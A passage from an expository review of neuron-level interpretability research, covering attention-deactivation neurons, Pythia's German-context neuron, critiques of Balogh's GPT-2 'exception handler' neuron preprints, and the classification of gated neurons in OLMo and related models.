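A head computes a query vector from the stream at the current token and a key vector from the stream at each token it can attend to. A token's score is the dot product of the query with that token's key, divided by a constant. When a neuron writes to the stream at the current token, it changes the query and therefore the scores. If W is the matrix that produces the head's queries and k₀ is its key for the first token, then

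change in the first token's score = aᵢ (Wvᵢ · k₀) / (s√d)

Here s is the divisor from the normalisation before the attention block, which we again hold fixed, and d is the number of coordinates in the query (64 in this model). The formula resembles the one for a neuron's direct effect on a logit. Since k₀ is the same for every text, we can again work out the direction of the effect without running the model on many examples.

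Gurnee and colleagues used this to score every pair of a neuron and a head:

score of neuron i for head h = (Wvᵢ · k₀) / |vᵢ|

A neuron with a positive score should increase the head's attention to the first token when it fires, which reduces the head's output. A neuron with a negative score should do the opposite. Neo and colleagues used the reverse of this score to find heads that activate a given neuron.

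The score can mislead because it covers only the first token. A change in the query affects the attention scores of all the tokens, and as with logits, only the differences between them matter. The score also doesn't account for how strongly the neuron fires or how long its output vector is, so a high-scoring neuron may have little effect on real text.

### Path ablation of neuron 3594

Of the 4,096 neurons in layer 4, neuron 3594 has the highest score for head 0 in layer 5. Gurnee and colleagues tested its effect on the head with path ablation. They ran the model normally and recorded the head's attention to the first token and the length of the head's output vector. They then subtracted the neuron's contribution, aᵢvᵢ, from the head's input at the current token and measured both again.

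Gurnee and colleagues repeated this for a random sample of tokens from the second half of each text, since a head has few other tokens to attend to near the beginning. When the neuron was active, removing its contribution reduced the head's attention to the first token and increased the norm of the head's output. The neuron therefore normally reduces the head's output, and the researchers call it an attention deactivation neuron.

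Path ablation isolates the neuron's effect on this head, but it doesn't show whether the switch matters for the prediction, because a head can have a long output vector that later layers hardly use. Gurnee and colleagues measured only the head's attention and the length of its output vector, and they plotted the effects without giving an average size. They also didn't identify what makes neuron 3594 fire or what head 0 does when it is on.

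### Neurons that help create the sink

Neuron 3594 relies on an existing sink, which other neurons help to create. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) traces this process in Llama 2. The first attention layer gives the first token a representation that is easy to separate from those of later tokens. An MLP neuron then responds to this difference and adds a very large vector to the residual stream at the first token. Heads in later layers attend strongly to tokens with such large vectors.

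To find the neurons responsible, the researchers zeroed those that wrote the longest vectors at the first token, which greatly reduced the length of the stream there. They report similar patterns in Llama 1, Llama 3 and Mistral. In the ablation, they measured the length of the stream rather than attention, so the result supports the first part of the explanation better than the last.

An MLP block also helps create the sink in GPT-2, according to *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026). Neutralising the start marker left the sink almost unchanged, but removing the vector that encodes the first position largely destroyed it. The sink depended on this position vector after the first MLP block had processed it.

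Neurons that help create a sink can affect every head that uses it, at every later token. They let heads switch off, but they don't select which head switches off at a given token. A neuron that writes at the current token can make that selection, because it changes the query there.

### The German-context neuron

A neuron can also control whether later neurons respond. The best-studied case is neuron 669 in layer 3 of Pythia 70M, which is active on German text. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2023) found neurons in this model that respond to particular languages. *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models* (Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues, 2023) then studied how the German neuron affects later layers.

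They first used European Parliament debates in German and English to confirm that the neuron detects German. A classifier using only this neuron's activation distinguished the two languages with an F1 score of 0.97, where 1 is perfect. They then fixed the activation at its average on English text, so that later layers received the signal they would normally get for English. This raised the loss on German text by more than 10%.

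Part of this effect is direct, because the neuron's output weights raise the logits of common German tokens and leave those of common English tokens almost unchanged. Quirke and colleagues measured the direct and indirect effects separately and found that both were large. To measure the direct effect, they ablated the neuron while holding the outputs of all later components at their values from a normal run, so that only the neuron's own contribution to the logits could change. To measure the indirect effect, they left the neuron intact but gave the later components the outputs they had produced in a run with the neuron ablated.

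The indirect effect comes partly from what Quirke and colleagues call contextual n-grams. An n-gram is a sequence of tokens, and the model has learned the continuations of many common German n-grams. Some sequences need a different continuation in each language. For example, "war" means "was" in German, so different words should usually follow it in German and English. According to Quirke and colleagues, later neurons recognise and continue German n-grams only if the German neuron is active.

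A threshold is enough to produce this behaviour. Suppose a later ReLU neuron has a bias of −3 and receives 2 when the right tokens are present and another 2 when the German neuron fires. With both inputs, it outputs 1 and promotes the German continuation. With only one, the sum is −1, which ReLU turns into zero. The real mechanism is probably more complicated. Quirke and colleagues note that the contextual n-grams don't correspond to individual neurons, and the German neuron seems to control patterns spread over many later neurons.

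They tested this on 189 trigrams, or sequences of three tokens. In the fully trained model, ablating the German neuron more than doubled the loss on these trigrams, and nearly all of the increase was indirect. The loss is the negative logarithm of the right token's probability, so doubling the loss squares that probability, for example from 0.8 to 0.64.

These figures describe only German trigrams that Quirke and colleagues selected because the model normally predicted them well, predicted them much worse after the ablation, and showed a larger indirect effect than direct effect on them. The selection therefore guaranteed much of the result, as they acknowledge. They also placed each trigram after 20 random common German tokens to check that the model was using the trigram rather than the rest of the passage. A further test would be to switch the neuron on in English text that contains the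 same tokens. If the neuron gates the n-grams, the German continuations should become more likely there by more than its direct effect can explain.

### How the German circuit formed in training

Pythia's developers published many checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, so Quirke and colleagues could follow the circuit as it formed. Around checkpoint 10, the model quickly learned to predict the German trigrams. Neurons that detect German appeared at about the same time, but the predictions didn't yet depend on them.

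By checkpoint 13, neuron 669 detected German text with an F1 score of 0.9. Yet ablating it at checkpoint 20 raised the loss on German text by only 0.4%, compared with more than 10% at checkpoint 100. Its effect on the trigrams was negligible before checkpoint 30 and then grew gradually. The model thus learned separately to recognise German and to continue German phrases, and only later used its recognition of German when continuing phrases. Quirke and colleagues call this a second-order circuit, meaning one built from existing parts.

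It is unclear why the model connected them. The connection doesn't seem to have helped it predict the trigrams, since those predictions hardly improved after checkpoint 10. Quirke and colleagues suspect that the connection reduces interference from superposition. Unrelated English text that partly activates a German n-gram's feature wouldn't turn it on unless the German neuron was active too. They didn't test this idea. They also chose these trigrams because the final model depends on the neuron to predict them, so the results may differ for other n-grams.

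The training history also shows that one can infer little from a neuron's ability to detect something. At some point, 229 neurons had an F1 score of at least 0.85 for detecting German. Most of them soon lost this ability, and ablating most of them had no noticeable effect on the loss in either language.

### Context neurons found from the weights

Finding neurons like these usually requires running a model on a lot of text. In *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, Alex Gibson looked for them in the first layer of GPT-2 Small using the weights and one short calibration text. The method relies on six of the layer's twelve attention heads, whose attention is spread over a wide stretch of text and depends only weakly on the tokens there.

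A head's attention weight for a token is a fraction whose denominator adds up terms for every token the head can see. One would normally have to run the model to find that denominator. For these six heads, it changes fairly little from text to text because it averages over so many tokens. Gibson therefore measured the denominators once, on the calibration text, and treated them as constants. The six heads' combined contribution to a neuron's input is then approximately

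p₁c(x₁) + p₂c(x₂) + … + pₙc(xₙ)

where xⱼ is the token at position j, pⱼ depends only on the position, and c is a fixed number for each token in the vocabulary. One can read what the neuron responds to from the tokens with the largest positive and negative values of c.

One neuron has its largest positive values for tokens such as "favour", "organisation", "BBC" and "Melbourne", and its largest negative values for "color", "gotten", "baseball" and "Texas". The neuron adds up this evidence and is active on Commonwealth English. It was not active on the calibration text, so the method can find neurons that respond to kinds of text absent from that sample. Other neurons respond to astronomy, religion or computer code. Gibson used a language model to label the neurons from their top tokens, but for some neurons these were only meaningless fragments.

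On 1,000 random web texts, the estimated contributions had a median correlation of 0.95 with the true ones. The estimates are worse for texts with an unusual share of common words like "the", such as the Bible, for which they are consistently too low. The method also suits GPT-2 better than most newer models, because rotary position encoding, which Pythia and Llama use, makes it harder to separate a token's position from its content.

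This study explains how neurons come to detect a context, which the work on the German neuron largely doesn't explain. But Gibson's accuracy test covers only what the six heads contribute to a neuron's input, not how the neuron affects later layers. The Commonwealth neuron could help later neurons choose between "colour" and "color", as the German neuron helps with German phrases, or it could have almost no effect, like most of the German detectors in Pythia.

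### How common switching is

GPT-2 Medium has about 18 million pairs of a neuron and a head in a later layer. Gurnee and colleagues show path ablations for six of these pairs. Three of the six neurons act on head 8 in layer 15, so the pairs involve only four heads. They were looking for strong examples, so the six pairs can't be used to estimate what share of neurons act this way. The result may also be specific to this copy of the model, because only 1% to 5% of neurons have close counterparts in copies trained from other random seeds. No replication in another model family seems to have been published.

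Attention to the first token is much better established. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) cites a finding by Federico Barbero and colleagues that almost 80% of the attention in Llama 3 405B goes to the first token. This suggests that many heads are nearly off much of the time, but it doesn't show that single neurons turn them off. A head's query depends on the whole residual stream at the current token, so the embedding, earlier heads and hundreds of neurons can all contribute to it.

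One attention head in Llama 2 7B is active on computer code but attends almost entirely to the first token on Wikipedia text, according to work by Tianyu Guo and colleagues described in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*. A neuron that detects code could switch this head. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* reports code-detecting neurons in a different model, Pythia 1B, but nobody seems to have tested whether such a neuron controls a head of this kind.

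## The GPT-2 Small neuron that signals a gate but does not act as one

Neuron 2123 in layer 11 of GPT-2 Small seems to be active exactly when the model treats a token differently, but to have almost no part in that treatment. Peter Balogh described it in two single-author preprints from 2026, and nobody else appears to have repeated his experiments. The first preprint presents the neuron as part of the "binary routing" mentioned at the start, but also includes an experiment in which switching it off made almost no difference. The second, *Darkness Visible*, calls the neuron "a diagnostic readout, not a causal gate".

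### Seven neurons that usually fire and one that usually doesn't

Layer 11 is the last layer of GPT-2 Small, and its MLP block has 3,072 neurons. Balogh picked out seven that each fire on between 79% and 91% of tokens, according to *Darkness Visible*. He calls these the consensus neurons and labels them by the text that activates them. Neuron 2, for example, fires on words like "and" and "but" in the middle of a clause, and neuron 2600 on dates, names and currency signs. Neuron 2123, which he calls the exception handler, tends to fire when few of the seven do.

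To see whether this pattern matters for predictions, he sorted about 500,000 tokens of Wikipedia text by how many of the seven neurons fired. He then removed the output of the whole MLP block and measured how much perplexity rose. Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the correct tokens.

| How many of the seven fire | Share of tokens | Neuron 2123 fires | Average length of the block's output | Rise in perplexity without the block |
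|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3% | 94.7% | 194 | 43.3% |
| 2 | 3.8% | 56.5% | 126 | 31.6% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 10.3% | 89 | 19.1% |
| 6 | 29.2% | 1.4% | 76 | 14.7% |
| 7 | 25.9% | 0.5% | 70 | 10.1% |

The model depends more on the block when fewer of the seven fire. Neuron 2123 alone provides much the same information, since it is nearly always on in the first row and nearly always off in the last.

The pattern is gradual, though. Only 19% of the tokens that activate neuron 2123 activate none of the seven. The block also reduces loss on ordinary tokens. Tokens where at least five of the seven fire account for about 61% of the total reduction, while tokens in the first row account for only about 5% because they are so rare.

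### What happens without neuron 2123

Zeroing neuron 2123 alone changed perplexity by less than 0.1%, however many consensus neurons were firing. Forcing it on when all seven were firing had no measurable effect. So the model can make its larger corrections without the neuron, and activating the neuron isn't enough to start one.

The architecture prevents a neuron in the last block from doing most of what a gate would have to do. Neurons in the same block don't affect one another, and there is no later block to influence. Neuron 2123 and the seven consensus neurons therefore can't route information in the strict sense.

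A neuron can still reliably indicate a correction under these conditions. Suppose the first coordinate of the stream is 2 when a token needs a correction and 0 when it doesn't. A hundred ReLU neurons have input weights (1, 0), and each raises the right token's logit by 0.03 when it fires. Any one of these neurons fires exactly when the model makes the correction. But switching that neuron off only reduces the correction from 3 to 2.97. Forcing it on at another token adds only 0.03, because the other ninety-nine neurons read the first coordinate separately and stay off.

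GPT-2 Small computes every neuron for every token and adds up the results, without branching. The first preprint makes this easy to miss because it writes the block's behaviour as computer code. In one example, the code applies a "function word correction" if a certain neuron is on and seven others are off, and uses a linear default if no such pattern matches.

For a third preprint, *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (2026), Balogh built a gate that, unlike neuron 2123, controls which calculation the model performs. He trained a small function that determines from each token's input to an MLP block whether to run the full block or replace it with a single matrix multiplication. In GPT-2 Medium, the single multiplication could replace 40% of the MLP computations with no measurable loss.

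### A neuron that others had already studied

Neuron 2123 can affect other components' contributions only by changing s, the divisor in the final normalisation. Stolfo and colleagues studied it as one of six entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small two years before Balogh's preprints, neither of which cites their work. They found that the neuron's average activation changed considerably when a passage repeated, and dropped when they effectively switched off an induction head in layer 5.

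In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh describes the neuron differently, as activated by word fragments and other points where the model's prediction of what comes next is still uncertain, and inhibited by complete content words. Both descriptions could be right, since one comes from ordinary Wikipedia text and the other from deliberately repeated passages. An experiment that varied repetition and word fragments separately could show how much each contributes.

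The earlier work may also explain one of Balogh's odder results. He grouped neuron 2123 with 19 others that often fire alongside it and zeroed them in sets.

| Neurons set to zero | Number | Change in perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| "Core", including 2123 | 5 | +0.2% |
| "Differentiators" | 10 | +1.3% |
| "Specialists" | 5 | −0.3% |
| All of these | 20 | +2.1% |

When neuron 2123 is strongly active, the five core neurons produce 54% of the length of the group's output vector, but removing them has little effect. Balogh explains this by saying that they push towards common words such as "the" and "and", which the rest of the residual stream already does. However, two of the five, 2123 and 2910, are entropy neurons, whose output vectors would be long and have little effect on any particular word even if the rest of the stream supplied nothing similar.

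Removing the five core neurons also affected tokens differently, raising perplexity by 2.4% where few consensus neurons fired and lowering it by 0.4% where many did. Balogh tested neuron 2123 separately at each level of consensus, so averaging opposite effects across levels can't explain its null result. Smaller effects could still cancel within a level, as they partly do for an entropy neuron that reduces confidence in both right and wrong predictions.

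Removing the whole block raised perplexity by 16.9% over all tokens, about eight times as much as removing all 20 neurons together. Most of the block's benefit must therefore come from the other neurons, which Balogh says he can't interpret individually.

### How strong the pattern is

Balogh reports that neuron 2123 and neuron 2 are 95.7% mutually exclusive, meaning that they seldom fire on the same token. But neuron 2123 is off for almost 89% of tokens, so the figure would be about 89% even if the two neurons fired independently. They overlap less than half as often as they would by chance, so the relationship is real, but it is much further from a perfect switch than 95.7% suggests.

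The firing rates in the first table are better evidence. The neuron's overall firing rate is the same for every row, so it can't explain a fall from 94.7% to 0.5%. Balogh's comparisons with randomly chosen neurons also support this gradual pattern more than they support the exclusivity.

He ran another control on a GPT-2 with random weights, where neuron 2123's firing rate varied by less than 2 percentage points with the number of consensus neurons firing. Training must therefore have produced the pattern. This was expected, because the eight neurons with these indices are arbitrary in an untrained model, and there is no reason to expect them to be related.

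The choice of the seven neurons is also partly circular. One criterion in *Darkness Visible* is that a neuron's output weights resemble the block's average output at positions of high consensus, but finding those positions requires a list of consensus neurons. The list may still be good, but Balogh found the same seven again using the same criteria, which doesn't confirm it independently.

The evidence that the routing is binary is weaker. Balogh measured how far each token's MLP output was from the best linear prediction. He then trained a classifier to identify the quarter of tokens with the largest distances, using only whether each of eight neurons was on or off. The classifier was right 79.2% of the time, compared with 75% for always answering "no".

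The classifier scored 78.8% when it used the exact activations instead of the on-off states. Neither version does much better than guessing, so the comparison is weak support for Balogh's conclusion that reducing the activations to on and off loses essentially nothing. The exact activations were clearly better for predicting the length of the block's output, explaining 36% of the variation compared with 22% for the on-off states. The eight neurons also include only one of the consensus neurons, 2600, and leave out neuron 2123, so the classifier's results reveal little about either.

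Balogh's other argument for switching is that smooth curves describe the block poorly. He fitted polynomials of up to degree seven to the part of the output that a linear map misses, and in the most nonlinear layers they never explained more than 6% of the variation. But polynomials are only one kind of smooth function, and a sum of thousands of neurons with different thresholds could be just as hard to fit with them, even without the block as a whole switching between two paths.

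### Where the two preprints disagree

Both preprints report that neuron 2123 fires on 11.3% of tokens, but they use different thresholds to get that number.

| Activation counts as firing if above | First preprint | Darkness Visible |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11.3% | 70.9% |
| 1.0 | 6.2% | 11.3% |

Part of the difference at 0.1 could arise because the second preprint ignores the sign of the activation, so a neuron that looks "off" may count as firing when GeLU returns a value below −0.1. This can't explain the difference at 1.0, because GeLU never returns a value as low as −1.0.

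The results for the seven consensus neurons also differ between the two papers. In the first preprint, all seven were inactive on 2.3% of tokens. In the corresponding experiment in *Darkness Visible*, all seven were inactive on only 206 of 204,800 tokens, or 0.1%. The kinds of token seem to differ too. Balogh first described them as mostly function words such as "a" and "to", after which the next word is easy to predict. He later described 27% of them as paragraph breaks and rare word fragments, and reported that function words and punctuation dominate among the tokens on which all seven fire.

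The probabilities also show that the two groups can't be the same. In the first preprint, removing the MLP gave a perplexity of 7.7 on tokens where none of the seven fired. The right token's average probability was therefore at least 1/7.7, or 13%, so the top token's average was at least 13% too. *Darkness Visible* reports that the top token's average probability before the MLP was 5.7% for such tokens.

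The exclusivity reported in the first preprint also seems to disappear in the second. Balogh compared how often each neuron fires when neuron 2123 is strongly active with how often it fires overall. Five of the seven consensus neurons fired about as often as usual, with ratios between 0.96 and 1.01. If they fired with neuron 2123 as rarely as the first preprint reports, the ratios should be well below 1. The discrepancy may again come from how negative activations are counted, in which case the exclusivity depends on a choice of definition.

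Balogh checked six thresholds from 0.01 to 1.0, and at each one the consensus neurons and neuron 2123 tended to fire on different tokens. But the smallest spread he reports is 0.11, far below the 94.3 percentage points of the main result, so the direction of the pattern looks more dependable than its size.

### Whether the MLP does harm on ordinary tokens

In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh argues that the MLP makes predictions worse when five or more of the seven neurons fire. He reports that, on average, the MLP lowers the correct token's probability by 0.020 when all seven fire and raises it by 0.187 when none does. He suggests that a model could predict better by skipping the block where all seven fire, although he leaves the effect on perplexity open.

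The first preprint had already measured that effect. On tokens where all seven fired, perplexity was 39.5 with the block and 43.5 without it, so skipping the block makes predictions worse by this measure. Balogh's two results look contradictory, but both can be true of the same predictions. Here are two made-up ones, with the probability of the right token in each case:

| | Without the MLP | With the MLP |
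|---|---|---|
| First prediction | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Second prediction | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Average probability | 0.425 | 0.405 |
| Perplexity | 5.0 | 4.4 |

The MLP lowers the probability of the first prediction by 0.06 and raises that of the second by 0.02, so the average probability falls by 0.020. But perplexity depends on relative changes. The first probability falls by 7.5% and the second rises by 40%, so the MLP lowers perplexity.

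A model trained to predict text learns to maximise the average log probability of the correct tokens, which is the same as minimising perplexity. Training should therefore favour a small loss on nearly certain predictions if it brings a proportionally larger gain on unlikely ones. Neuron 2378, one of Balogh's ten differentiators, has much the same effect when it lowers the model's confidence.

The MLP also improves the model's top choices. Where all seven neurons fired, it moved the right token into first place 7,674 times and out of first place 3,530 times, a net gain on about 5% of those tokens. The block looks harmful there on only one of the three measures. Skipping it could still be worthwhile to save computing time, but the model would rank the right token first less often.

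### Dai's method in the last layer of GPT-2

Balogh also used layer 11 to test whether the knowledge neurons that Dai and colleagues found in BERT store facts. He applied their attribution method to 20 factual prompts in GPT-2 Small and kept the 20 top-scoring neurons for each prompt. On average, 7.3 of these were among the seven consensus neurons and the 20 neurons he had grouped around neuron 2123, compared with 0.18 expected by chance. Eight neurons each appeared in the top 20 for 16 to 19 of the prompts, even though the answers included ones as different as "Paris", "Jupiter" and "Au".

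A neuron that scores highly for nearly every answer is unlikely to store any particular one of them. Balogh acknowledges that the comparison with random choice exaggerates the overlap, because the method favours influential neurons and his 27 include some. The recurrence of the same eight neurons doesn't have this weakness.

He then set each prompt's top 20 neurons to zero. The right answer's probability rose by 8.0 percentage points on average. It rose for 17 of the 20 prompts, by up to 24.3 points, and fell clearly for only one. Ablating attention heads lowered the probability by 1.4 points. Balogh interprets this to mean that attention brings the fact into the residual stream and these neurons then push the output towards common function words, so removing them lets the fact reach the output.

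The rise is strange because removing neurons with high positive scores should normally make the answer less probable. The ranking may have used the size of the score and ignored its sign. The top 20 would then include neurons that make the answer less probable, and zeroing those would make it more probable. In that case the experiment would show that these neurons influence the answer, but it would not test the kind of neuron that Dai and colleagues selected.

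It also differs from the original in how it selects neurons and which model it uses. Dai and colleagues kept only neurons that recurred across several wordings of a fact, about four per fact, whereas Balogh took 20 for each prompt. Some of his neurons might not have passed that filter. BERT, unlike GPT-2 Small, reads the text on both sides of a missing word, so Balogh leaves open whether its neurons would behave the same way.

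The main limitation is that Balogh searched only the last layer, layer 11, and earlier layers may already have retrieved the answer by then. A further test on 160 factual prompts is consistent with this. Balogh summed the outputs of the roughly 3,040 other neurons in layer 11 and checked how highly the sum ranked the right answer. The right answer reached the top ten for 18 prompts, mostly ones with few plausible continuations, such as "300,000 km per" followed by "second". For a prompt about France, "Paris" ranked 6,092nd, although the complete model ranked it fifth. So this block probably doesn't supply the capital of France, but an earlier one could.

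For the same reason, the results don't support Balogh's claim that ROME, the editing method of Meng and colleagues, changes routing decisions rather than stored facts. ROME edits middle layers, which these experiments leave out. "Routing" also isn't the best word for what neurons in the last layer do. If they push the prediction towards function words and away from the right answer, they are suppressing that answer through their own output.

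Balogh ran a swap that could distinguish storage from general influence. For five pairs of countries, he copied the top 20 neurons' activations from a prompt about one country's capital into a prompt about the other's. None of the swaps transferred the answer, and the probability of the first country's capital changed by less than 0.02 percentage points. This agrees with the swaps on multiple-choice questions described earlier, but Balogh treats five pairs as only a consistency check.

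### Other layers and larger models

Balogh also gives conflicting accounts of where in GPT-2 Small the pattern occurs. In the first preprint, he finds some version of it in the first layer and the last five of twelve. In *Darkness Visible*, he finds nothing comparable before the last layer (layer 11) and argues that the structure forms only there, where the model can adjust a prediction for the last time.

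The second conclusion depends on an uneven comparison. In the other layers, Balogh used an automatic search for groups of neurons that fire together, scoring each pair by the number of tokens where both fire divided by the number where at least one does. The best score was 0.384, in layer 10, compared with 0.998 for the neurons he already knew about in layer 11. But when he ran the automatic search on layer 11, the best score was only 0.123. Because the search missed the known group in layer 11, it can't show that the other layers have no such groups.

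The tests on larger models are similarly uninformative. In GPT-2 Medium, Balogh looked at layer 11 again and found no trace of the pattern. But that model has 24 layers, so layer 11 is near the middle, and he later predicted that the pattern should appear in the last one. He also reused the neuron numbers from GPT-2 Small. Neuron 2123 in GPT-2 Medium has different weights and no special connection to neuron 2123 in GPT-2 Small, so there was no reason to expect them to behave the same way.

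For GPT-2 Large, Balogh did examine the last of the 36 layers, but he used the same neuron indices from GPT-2 Small. Neuron 2123 fired on 1.6% of tokens when none of the seven consensus neurons fired and on about 10% when three did, the opposite of the trend in GPT-2 Small. A proper test would require searching the last layer of each model for its own consensus and exception neurons. Balogh leaves this to future work, along with the possibility that the pattern arises only in small models, whose narrow MLP blocks might force neurons into sharper on-off behaviour.

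## Neurons with a built-in gate in Llama, Gemma and OLMo

The GPT-2 neurons in the earlier cases compare the residual stream with one set of input weights. Neurons in many recent models, including Llama, Gemma and OLMo, compare it with two sets and multiply the results, so one result acts as a gate on the other. The gate controls only the neuron's own output, so it doesn't route information in the strict sense. But it lets a neuron write its output vector with either sign, which makes the neuron's effect harder to predict from its weights.

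### Two readings multiplied together

Noam Shazeer proposed this design for transformers in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020). Each neuron has gate weights gᵢ, linear-input weights kᵢ and output weights vᵢ. Its activation is

aᵢ = Swish(gᵢ · x) × (kᵢ · x)

and it adds aᵢvᵢ to the stream, like any other MLP neuron. Swish divides its input z by 1 + e⁻ᶻ, which gives a curve much like GeLU's. Llama and OLMo use Swish, while Gemma uses GeLU in its place. Only the gate reading passes through this function, as *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) notes for all four of the models it studies, including versions of Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. The other reading stays linear, so it can be negative as well as positive.

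Suppose a neuron's output weights add 0.5 to a token's logit per unit of activation. With a gate reading of 2 or −2 and a linear reading of 1 or −1, there are four cases:

| Gate reading | Linear reading | Swish of the gate reading | Activation | Change in logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.76 | 1.76 | +0.88 |
| 2 | −1 | 1.76 | −1.76 | −0.88 |
| −2 | 1 | −0.24 | −0.24 | −0.12 |
| −2 | −1 | −0.24 | 0.24 | +0.12 |

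An open gate can therefore add to a logit or subtract from it, depending on the linear reading. A closed gate still passes some of the linear reading, with the sign reversed. Swish reaches its minimum of about −0.28 when its input is near −1.3 and returns towards zero as the input becomes more negative, so a closed gate passes at most about 28% of the linear reading. With GeLU, which Gemma uses, the four changes would be about ±0.98 and ±0.02, so Gemma's gates close more tightly at these readings.

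A gated neuron's activation can be positive or negative, which complicates vocabulary projection. A negative activation reverses the neuron's ranking and promotes the tokens at the bottom of the list. Which end counts as the top is also arbitrary, because flipping the signs of both kᵢ and vᵢ leaves the neuron's behaviour unchanged. The neuron also multiplies two readings, so anyone tracing a prediction back through it has to divide the credit between them.

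### Six classes of gated neuron

*Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers From Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) classifies neurons by the cosine similarities between their gate, linear-input and output weight vectors. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. When the gate is open, a neuron with similar linear-input and output weights adds more of the direction it reads (enrichment), while a neuron with opposite weights removes some of that direction (depletion). The class is "conditional" if the gate weights point elsewhere, so that the gate responds to something other than the direction the neuron writes.

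The researchers counted two vectors as aligned if their cosine was above 0.5 or below −0.5. The examples and shares below are from OLMo-7B, which has 32 layers (numbered from zero) and 352,256 neurons. The shares include neurons that they label as atypical members of a class.

| Class | Output weights against linear-input weights | Output weights against gate weights | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
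| Enrichment | Similar | Aligned | Layer 28, neuron 4737: "review" | 0.07% |
| Conditional enrichment | Similar | Not aligned | Layer 28, neuron 9766: "well" | 34.7% |
| Depletion | Opposite | Aligned | Layer 31, neuron 9634: "again" | 0.2% |
| Conditional depletion | Opposite | Not aligned | Layer 29, neuron 10900: "these" | 3.5% |
| Proportional change | Not aligned | Aligned | Layer 30, neuron 10972: "when" | 6.8% |
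| Orthogonal output | Not aligned | Not aligned | Layer 29, neuron 4180: "there" | 54.6% |

The enrichment neuron promotes "review" when the residual stream already points towards that word, for example after the description of an e-book. The conditional enrichment neuron does the same for "well". In a sample of 20 million tokens, it activates most strongly on "Oh" where the text continues ", well".

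In the conditional depletion neuron, "depletion" means the weakening of a direction in the residual stream, not the suppression of a word. The neuron's two readings are positive when the stream points away from "these", and its gate also responds to words like "today" and "nowadays". The neuron then weakens the direction pointing away from "these", which makes "these" more likely. This suits texts about the present, where "these days" is a natural phrase.

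In a proportional change neuron, the gate tests for the direction that the neuron writes, and a linear reading of a different direction sets the 	size and sign of what it writes. The example neuron promotes "when" if "when" is absent from the residual stream and words about time are present. If words about time are also absent, it suppresses "when" further. The example orthogonal output neuron responds to signs of "here" by promoting "there", as in "here or there".

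The boundaries between classes are less sharp than the names suggest. The cosine between the gate and output weights is 0.505 for the "review" neuron and −0.499 for the "these" neuron, so a slightly different threshold would move either one into another class. "Orthogonal" is also a loose description. The "there" neuron counts as orthogonal with a cosine of −0.41, whereas two random vectors with 4,096 coordinates, as in OLMo-7B's stream, typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero. When they plot all the neurons, Gerstner and Schütze acknowledge that many in the orthogonal class belong to clusters that lean towards enrichment or depletion.

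### How the classes change with depth

The researchers applied the classification to 12 models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral, OLMo, Qwen and Yi families. In the early-middle layers of every model, conditional enrichment was the most common class after orthogonal output. In Llama 3.2 3B, 25% of all neurons fell outside the orthogonal class, and up to 50% did in layers 7 to 11. More than 80% of these were conditional enrichment neurons. In later layers, the typical cosine between linear-input and output weights dropped below zero, and depletion neurons appeared mostly in the last few layers.

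Some models partly depart from this pattern. In a Yi model, 68% of the neurons in the first layer were conditional enrichment neurons. The layers after it had almost none, until a second group appeared around layers 11 to 17. OLMo-1B had many conditional depletion neurons just past the middle, with a peak of 17% in layer 9 of 16.

Gurnee and colleagues had found nearly the opposite order in GPT-2, where neurons that write against their own input are mostly in the earlier layers. Conclusions from GPT-2 may therefore not hold for gated models, even when the neurons have similar labels.

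Gerstner and Schütze suggest that conditional enrichment neurons carry out an early step in recalling facts, in which the model adds related information to its representation of a name. For example, neuron 6517 in layer 4 of OLMo-7B activates on "Ireland". Its gate weights favour words related to Ireland, its linear-input weights favour many words, including "Irish" and "Dublin", and its output weights point away from "UK" and "London".

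A neuron whose output resembles its input could add something new in this way. The "well" neuron's linear-input and output weights have a cosine of 0.60, so only 36% of the squared length of its output vector lies along the direction of its linear-input weights. But the researchers based their account of the Ireland neuron on a quick look at its weights, and they left the ablation experiments that could test it to later work.

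### Two readings that test for one concept

In most of the neurons, the gate and linear-input weights are nearly perpendicular. Still, in several of their examples, Gerstner and Schütze found that both weight vectors seemed to detect the same concept. They call this double checking. In the "there" neuron, the two vectors have a cosine of −0.03, yet "here" is among the top tokens for both.

This is possible because two perpendicular vectors can both point partly towards a third. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) each have a cosine of 0.71 with (1, 1). Suppose (1, 1) represents the concept, the gate weights are (1, 0) and the linear-input weights are (0, 1). The neuron's activation is then 0.73 for the concept and −0.73 for the stream (1, −1), which matches only the gate. If both weight vectors were (1, 0), the activation would be 0.73 for both (1, 1) and (1, −1).

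A partial match can reverse what the neuron writes. Neuron 8607 in layer 25 of OLMo-7B may be an example, since all three of its weight vectors relate to cities. Gerstner and Schütze think that when its gate detects a city but its linear reading doesn't confirm it, the neuron promotes other meanings of the name, such as the French government for "Paris".

They write that perpendicular weights like those in the small example allow positive activations only for streams where both readings are positive. But the activation is also weakly positive when both readings are negative. For the stream (−1, −1), it is 0.27, more than a third of its value for the concept.

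It is also unclear how common double checking is. Nearly perpendicular weights aren't evidence for it, because unrelated vectors would be nearly perpendicular too. The researchers chose the main examples because their output weights strongly favour a few tokens, and all of these neurons are in the last four layers.

### Reading the four cases separately

In *GLUScope*, Gerstner and Schütze (2026) later released a tool that shows how often each of the four sign cases occurs for a neuron and which texts produce the strongest activations in each. They ran OLMo-7B on about 20 million tokens of its training data and used the "again" neuron as their main example. *GLUScope* reverses the signs of this neuron's linear-input and output weights compared with the 2025 study, which doesn't change its behaviour. With these signs, the output weights promote "again", while both readings are positive when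 the stream leans away from "again".

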